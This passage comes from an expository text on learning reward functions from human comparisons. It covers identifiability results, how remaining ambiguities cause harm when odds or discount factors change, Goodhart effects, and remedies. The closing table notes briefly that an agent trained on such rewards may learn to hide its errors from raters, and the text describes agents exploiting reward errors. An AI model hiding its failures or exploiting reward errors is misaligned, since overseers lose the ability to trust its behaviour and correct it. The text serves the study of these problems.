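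### Can the learner infer the rater model too?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the rater model and the reward cannot both be learned from the same data without further assumptions. Learning the rater model this way therefore still requires assumptions about the rater, which may be wrong.

A person can be described as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner knows the person's behaviour π perfectly and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward can also produce the larger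 set of observations.

The natural reply is that such a planner is contrived and that the learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and argue that this makes matters worse:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour. A program for any valid pair therefore becomes a program for the behaviour with a short addition, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
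2. Some useless pairs are almost that simple. One combines a planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
3. A realistic account has to describe the person's biases separately from their goals, which takes a longer program. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the useless pairs.

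We can also get the same behaviour from exactly the opposite goals, with a program that is hardly longer, by reversing the sign of the reward and using a planner that reverses it back.

A person who answers comparisons also has a policy, with the pair on the screen as the state and the answer as the action, so the argument applies to raters. A Boltzmann rater with reward R and β = 1 gives the same answers as one with reward −R and β = −1, who tends to choose what they like less. Confusing these two raters trains an agent to do the opposite of what the rater wants. A regret rater with reward R also gives the same answers as a return rater with reward A*, but confusing them is fairly harmless in the original environment.

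The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language. One could design a language that describes the true pair with a single symbol, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call their main results semi-formal. Their impossibility result that assumes no preference for simplicity does not depend on the choice of language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. They note that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must share some of these assumptions. For comparisons, assuming only that the rater picks the option they prefer more than half the time rules out a rater whose choices reverse their preferences, and one whose answers have nothing to do with the reward.

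With a few more assumptions, Marklund and Van Roy's learner can infer the rater's reward and expectations together. This works because the form of the score is fixed in advance. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that comparisons may need weaker assumptions than demonstrations do, because a rater sees outcomes and can indicate whether they are good, while a demonstrator's actions don't necessarily show whether the demonstrator got what they wanted.

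Learning the planner with a neural network has had less success. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) replaced a fixed assumption about the demonstrator's biases with a planner that the learner could adjust. This sometimes led to better rewards than a wrong assumption did. But an adjustable planner is only an approximation, and switching to it from an exact one reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

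Skalse and Abate point out that the impossibility argument applies to a learner that infers the reward and the rater model together from the same data. A designer can avoid this problem by studying the rater separately, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery task. A designer who then uses the resulting rater model elsewhere must assume that people judge the same way when the reward is their own. In the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, untrained raters matched the regret model about equally well in the delivery and spaceship tasks. This supports the assumption only mildly, because in both tasks people steered a vehicle across a grid and had learned the rewards from the researchers.

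## When does the remaining ambiguity cause harm in a new setting?

Designers usually also use a reward function outside the setting where they learned it. They may collect comparisons in a simulator and then train a real robot, or raise the discount factor to make an agent more patient. An ambiguity that never affects the best policy in the first setting can determine what the agent does in the second.

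### When the odds change

Suppose a robot can send a parcel by road, which earns 2, or by drone. The wind carries the drone to a north or south pad with equal probability, and a delivery to either pad earns 1. If the rewards were instead 101 for the north pad and −99 for the south pad, the drone would still earn 1 on average, so the robot should use the road under both reward functions. The two functions differ by successor redistribution, so a regret rater's answers can't distinguish them.

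The company then moves the robot to a valley where the wind blows north 90% of the time. The drone is still worth 1 under the true rewards. Under the other reward function it is worth 0.9 × 101 − 0.1 × 99 = 81, so the robot sends every parcel by drone.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues applies to every state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. For any numbers assigned to these pairs, some successor redistribution of the true reward is harmless in the old environment but makes those numbers the pairs' expected rewards in the new one.

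The proof treats each action separately. The altered rewards must have the right average under the old odds and the chosen number, L, as their average under the new odds. For the drone, with rewards x and y for the two pads, this means

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L.

The equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions each sum to one and so can't be multiples of each other. Here the solution is x = (L − 0.2)/0.8 and y = 2 − x. Choosing L = 81 gives x = 101 and y = −99, and choosing L = −79 swaps the two rewards.

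Skalse and Abate prove a stronger version for any data source that successor redistribution doesn't affect. Even if the transition probabilities change in only one state, and only slightly, some pairs of reward functions that fit the data have a STARC distance in the new environment at or arbitrarily near the maximum of 1. The altered rewards can be large enough to outweigh everything else in the reward function.

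This depends on the rewards being unbounded. If the designer knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the drone's apparent value must stay between 0.82 and 1.18 when the wind changes from 50% to 51%, but it could be anywhere from −6.2 to 8.2 when the wind changes to 90%.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a learner will choose a harmful function. A neural network that tends to give similar outcomes similar rewards will probably learn something closer to 1 and 1 than to 101 and −99. But the robot's behaviour in the new valley then depends on this tendency, and the rater's answers provide no evidence for or against it.

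Successor redistribution disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues point out that this restriction is an assumption about what the rater values. If the pads earn 4 and −2, the drone is worth 1 when the wind blows north half the time and 3.4 when it blows north 90% of the time, so the robot should switch to the drone in the second case. But a learner that gives "send by drone" a single reward of 1 will keep using the road.

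### Return raters reveal what each outcome is worth

The choices of a return rater with Boltzmann noise can show which rewards are correct. If both pads earn 1, the rater picks each of them half the time, but if the north pad earns 101 and the other earns −99, the rater always picks the north pad. Rewards inferred from these choices stay correct when the wind changes.

Comparisons of whole trajectories by return cannot determine the reward's potential shaping, but this ambiguity is harmless under any transition probabilities as long as the discount factor stays the same and no state with a non-zero potential becomes terminal. In theory, return comparisons therefore transfer better than regret comparisons once the zero point is known.

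The weakness of regret appears even when the first environment is deterministic. In the sloping corridor, the optimal advantages are 0 for climbing and −0.61 for standing still. Suppose ice now makes the climb fail nine times in ten, and every attempt still has a reward of −3. An agent that keeps trying has an expected return of −16.3, while standing still returns −10, so the agent should stand still. A learner that treats the old advantages as rewards gives each attempt a reward of 0, so its agent keeps trying to climb no matter how many attempts fail. A learner that inferred a reward of −3 for climbing from return comparisons would stand still.

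But a return rater's comparisons reveal the sizes of outcomes only if the rater sometimes makes mistakes. Knox and colleagues tested this on small simulated grids where some cells gave a high or a low reward with equal probability and one safe cell gave 50. Each learner had 3,000 comparisons and modeled its rater with the score the rater actually used, either return or regret. When the risky cells gave 1,000 or −50, the agent should have taken the risk. The regret model reached near-optimal performance in all ten grids, but the return model did so in none, even with Boltzmann errors, because the rater practically never errs when the gaps are that large.

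These learners stayed in the environment that supplied their comparisons, so the result doesn't measure transfer. It does show that realistic return data may lack the outcome rewards that transfer depends on. A regret rater's comparisons reveal the right decision for the current odds but little about the right decision for other odds.

### The transfer test on 100 other maps

Knox and colleagues' test on 100 other delivery maps comes closest to checking this contrast with people's answers. The regret model did better at several of the seven sample sizes, but the difference was not statistically significant at any of them (p > 0.2).

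The test couldn't have exposed the theoretical weakness of regret, because every move on every map had only one possible outcome, so the odds never changed. The learned rewards were also weighted sums of features, which can't give arbitrary rewards to particular outcomes or cells. The result is somewhat reassuring for a designer who expects new maps with familiar objects, but it provides no evidence about moving from a calm valley to a windy one, where the odds do change.

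The features probably explain much of the success on new maps. Knox and colleagues note that a learner could instead give every possible move its own reward, but that those rewards wouldn't carry over to another task. With shared features, the penalty learned for a roadblock on one map applies to all the others. This works only if the features include everything the rater cares about.

### A new discount factor

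Potential shaping is harmless only for the discount factor in its formula. Suppose whole-trajectory comparisons in the sloping corridor, with γ = 0.9, lead the learner to these rewards:

| Move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near cell: leave | −1 | −1 |
| Near cell: step back | −1 | −19 |
| Far cell: climb | −3 | 17 |
| Far cell: stand still | −1 | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the learned return is 16.1 for walking out and 10 for standing still forever. The gap of 6.1 is correct, so the agent leaves. If the designer then raises γ to 0.99, the learned return is 16.0 for walking out and 100 for standing still, so the agent stays. The true returns at γ = 0.99 are −4.0 for walking out and −100 for standing still.

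Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in γ, however small, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. As with the odds, the compatible reward functions can be as far apart as the STARC distance allows. In the previous section, the learner assumed the wrong γ or the wrong odds, but here it was right about both, and the problem arises because they later changed.

Changes to the discount factor are routine. Knox and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning often needs a lower discount factor than the task's own, so designers may learn with one value and then plan with another. Return comparisons avoid the problem if the segments can be of any length, but regret comparisons don't, because they also leave potential shaping undetermined.

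Behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically rather than by a constant factor, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some number k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that the behaviour of someone who discounts this way isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

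Their example is a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits gives 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand, more than the 0 from going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

The same reversal can mislead a learner that uses comparisons. Suppose a return rater who discounts this way compares the whole plan with going home, and then compares exercising with going home from the gym. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the second stage is worth −1 and the whole plan is worth 1. The purchase must then have a reward of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so an agent trained on this reward buys a membership and goes straight home. Asking the rater about that behaviour would reveal the mistake.

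### Places that no comparison covered

Comparisons provide no information about rewards in states the agent couldn't reach during learning. Skalse and colleagues note that nobody can give a guarantee when the new environment has very different reachable states. The learned reward then depends mostly on how the learning program generalises.

Errors in such places do more damage than their average size suggests, because an optimising agent looks for the highest reward. Suppose someone opens 100 side rooms off a corridor after training, and each step in any room has a true reward of −1. The learned rewards are right on average, but each room's has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one room has a 16% chance of a positive learned reward. The highest learned reward among the 100 rooms is about +1.5 on average, and the agent can stay in that room forever.

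The remaining ambiguity can cause harm even if the environment stays the same, because a more capable agent can create a new setting. Raters usually see clips from an earlier, less capable agent, and training produces an agent that visits states those clips didn't show.

### Low error on the comparisons and a bad policy

A reward function can predict nearly every answer and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose raters compare moves from an agent that makes a certain dangerous move once in 1,000 moves. That move's true reward is −10, but its learned reward is 20. The learned rewards for all other moves are correct, and the highest is 10. A policy that maximizes the learned reward at each move would therefore choose the dangerous move whenever it is available.

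The average error over the data is 0.001 × 30 = 0.03. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains the dangerous move about twice, so even a learner that gets both pairs wrong can predict 99.8% of a noiseless rater's answers. A larger test set from the same source would give almost the same accuracy. But an agent that optimises the learned reward makes the dangerous move at every opportunity and loses 20 each time.

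A low average error in the learned reward guarantees a small loss only if the data also cover every move well. If every move makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, no single reward is off by more than ε/p. An agent that chooses one move then loses at most 2ε/p, and over a long task with discount factor γ the limit is 1/(1 − γ) times larger. With ε = 0.03, the one-move limit is 1.2 if p is 5% and 60 if p is 0.1%. A language model can write far more replies than any dataset contains, so p is zero and the bound puts no limit on the loss.

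In Gleave and colleagues' maze, an experimental case of the same kind, an error near one rarely visited place ruined the policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, reports another case. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues instead used the finished reward to train new agents from random starting points, and found failures in both small tabular tasks and continuous control. A likely reason is that feedback corrects the errors the first agent runs into, while a new agent explores differently and finds others.

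*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in a wide range of environments, training on an imperfect reward often raises the true return up to a critical point, after which more training lowers it.

For example, suppose a cleaning robot has one hour. The true reward is 2 per hour for cleaning the kitchen and 1 for the hall, but the learned reward function swaps these values. The robot starts out idle, and training adds time to each room in proportion to its learned reward. When the hour is full, the robot spends 20 minutes in the kitchen and 40 in the hall, for a true return of 1.33. Further training can only move time from the kitchen to the hall. Once the robot spends the whole hour in the hall, the learned return has risen from 1.67 to 2, and the true return has fallen to 1.

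The paper derives a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this decline. If the learned reward was right after all, stopping early loses some return, 0.33 in the example. The designer can't see the true return fall, so any such rule needs some limit on how wrong the learned reward could be.

### Combining different kinds of comparison

By Theorem 4.1 of Skalse and colleagues, mentioned earlier, combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either source alone if neither refines the other. In that case, some change to the reward leaves the first source's data the same but alters the second's. The combined data reveal that change, so they leave less ambiguity than the first source alone. The same argument applies with the sources swapped.

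In the sloping corridor, combining return and regret comparisons removes all the ambiguity. Return comparisons of two-move segments that don't continue past the exit leave only the constant shift c undetermined, while regret comparisons leave the potentials of the two cells undetermined. As long as walking out remains optimal, the shift changes the advantage of stepping back to −3.51 + 1.71c. If a regret rater picks leaving over stepping back 97% of the time, c must therefore be zero, and the return comparisons determine the rest of the reward.

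Collecting both kinds of answer from people would be less precise, since even the trained raters in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments often departed from the intended model. Skalse and colleagues report that most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities within one environment, so adding another source of the same kind may do little to reduce the ambiguity.

### Comparisons from several environments

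Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in more than one environment, as Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) did with people's behaviour. For the drone, a regret rater reports that flying is 1 worse than the road in the calm valley and also 1 worse in the windy one. The two averages must then be equal:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.9x + 0.1y.

This holds only if x = y, so the rewards of 101 and −99 no longer fit. With three pads, the learner would need three valleys, and none of the three sets of odds could be a weighted combination of the other two.

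The wind's probability should also differ a lot between the two environments, because the gap between x and y equals the difference between the two averages divided by the change in that probability. A change from 50% to 90% multiplies any error in the measured difference by 2.5, while a change from 50% to 51% multiplies it by 100.

### Choosing which segments to compare

The most useful pair is often one that two compatible reward functions rank differently. If a return rater compares landings on the two pads, a few answers can distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of 101 and −99, which even thousands of comparisons between roads could not do. If the important outcome can't happen in the first environment, a designer could show the rater a simulation of it, though people may judge imaginary outcomes less reliably.

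Segment length also matters when raters judge by return. Knox and colleagues varied the length from 1 to 20 moves on 30 simulated grids and found that longer segments led to near-optimal policies more often under the return model. The rank correlation between length and success averaged 0.80 for noiseless raters and 0.51 for raters with Boltzmann noise. Under the regret model, length made little visible difference. Longer segments cover more combinations of events, but they make it harder to tell which move the rater liked.

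Segments that end early determine the reward function's zero point only if the rater assumes that nothing of value follows the end. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds. If finishing frees a robot for another useful job, a rater may count that job in favour of finishing, and the learner will then infer too low a reward for each step of the current job.

After each round of training, the designer can also collect new comparisons using clips of the latest agent, which cover the places it has started to visit. McKinney and colleagues' results suggest testing the final reward on freshly trained agents as well, since a reward that works for one agent may have errors that only another would encounter.

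### Planning for the worst compatible reward

When the data fit several reward functions, an agent can choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a training method of this kind. In the windy valley, with rewards between −10 and 10, the drone could earn as little as −6.2, so the robot will take the road if it is known to earn 2. If the pads really earned 10 and −8, the robot would earn 6.2 less per parcel by taking the road than by using the drone.

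The rule can also depend on the number that the comparisons did not determine. Suppose the constant shift in the sloping corridor could be anything from 0 to 2. Walking out then returns between −3.9 and −0.1, and standing still forever returns between −10 and 10, so walking out has the better worst case.

An equally cautious designer might prefer to limit how much the agent can lose by choosing wrongly. Walking out does at most 10.1 worse than standing still, when the shift is 2. Standing still does at most 6.1 worse than walking out, when the shift is 0, so under this rule the designer would choose standing still from these two policies. The designer would learn more from one comparison that includes an episode that ends early than from choosing between the two rules.

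Worst-case planning is most useful for ambiguities that are impractical to remove, such as the rewards in unfamiliar situations. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as in language-model training, has a similar effect because it keeps the agent near behaviour raters have seen.

### What each ambiguity does

| What the comparisons leave open | Effect where the learner collected them | Effect in a new setting | Data that would remove it |
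|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scale | None on the ranking of policies; changes the balance with any penalty | The same | The rater's β, or one gap of known size |
| Potential shaping | None | None if only the odds change; a new discount factor can reverse the best policy | Noisy return comparisons of equal-length segments, or of segments of any length |
| Successor redistribution | None | Expected rewards can be anything wherever the odds change | Noisy return comparisons of single outcomes, or regret comparisons under several sets of odds |
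| Constant shift | None if the task never ends; otherwise the agent may refuse to finish or quit too soon | Becomes harmful if the new task can end early | Return comparisons with segments that end early |
| Rewards of moves the agent couldn't make | None on what the agent does | Arbitrary, and the agent may seek out the largest error | Comparisons that include those moves |
| Sizes of gaps between returns, with a noiseless rater | None if outcomes are certain and the rater compares whole trajectories; otherwise the best policy can be wrong | The agent may take bad gambles once outcomes become random | Comparisons of lotteries, or of long segments that mix outcomes |
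| Sizes of mistakes, with a noiseless regret rater | None for a perfect optimiser; an imperfect one may settle on a worse policy | The best policy can change with the odds or the discount factor | Error rates, then the data listed for shaping and redistribution |
| Discount factor, when a return rater compares single moves | The agent may be too patient or too impatient | The same | Return comparisons of longer segments |
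| A separate constant for each prompt | None when choosing between replies to one prompt | Misleads any use that adds or compares scores across prompts | Comparisons that link the prompts |
| Values of outcomes that look alike to the rater | The agent may learn to hide its errors | The same, and worse if hidden failures become more common | Observations that tell the outcomes apart |
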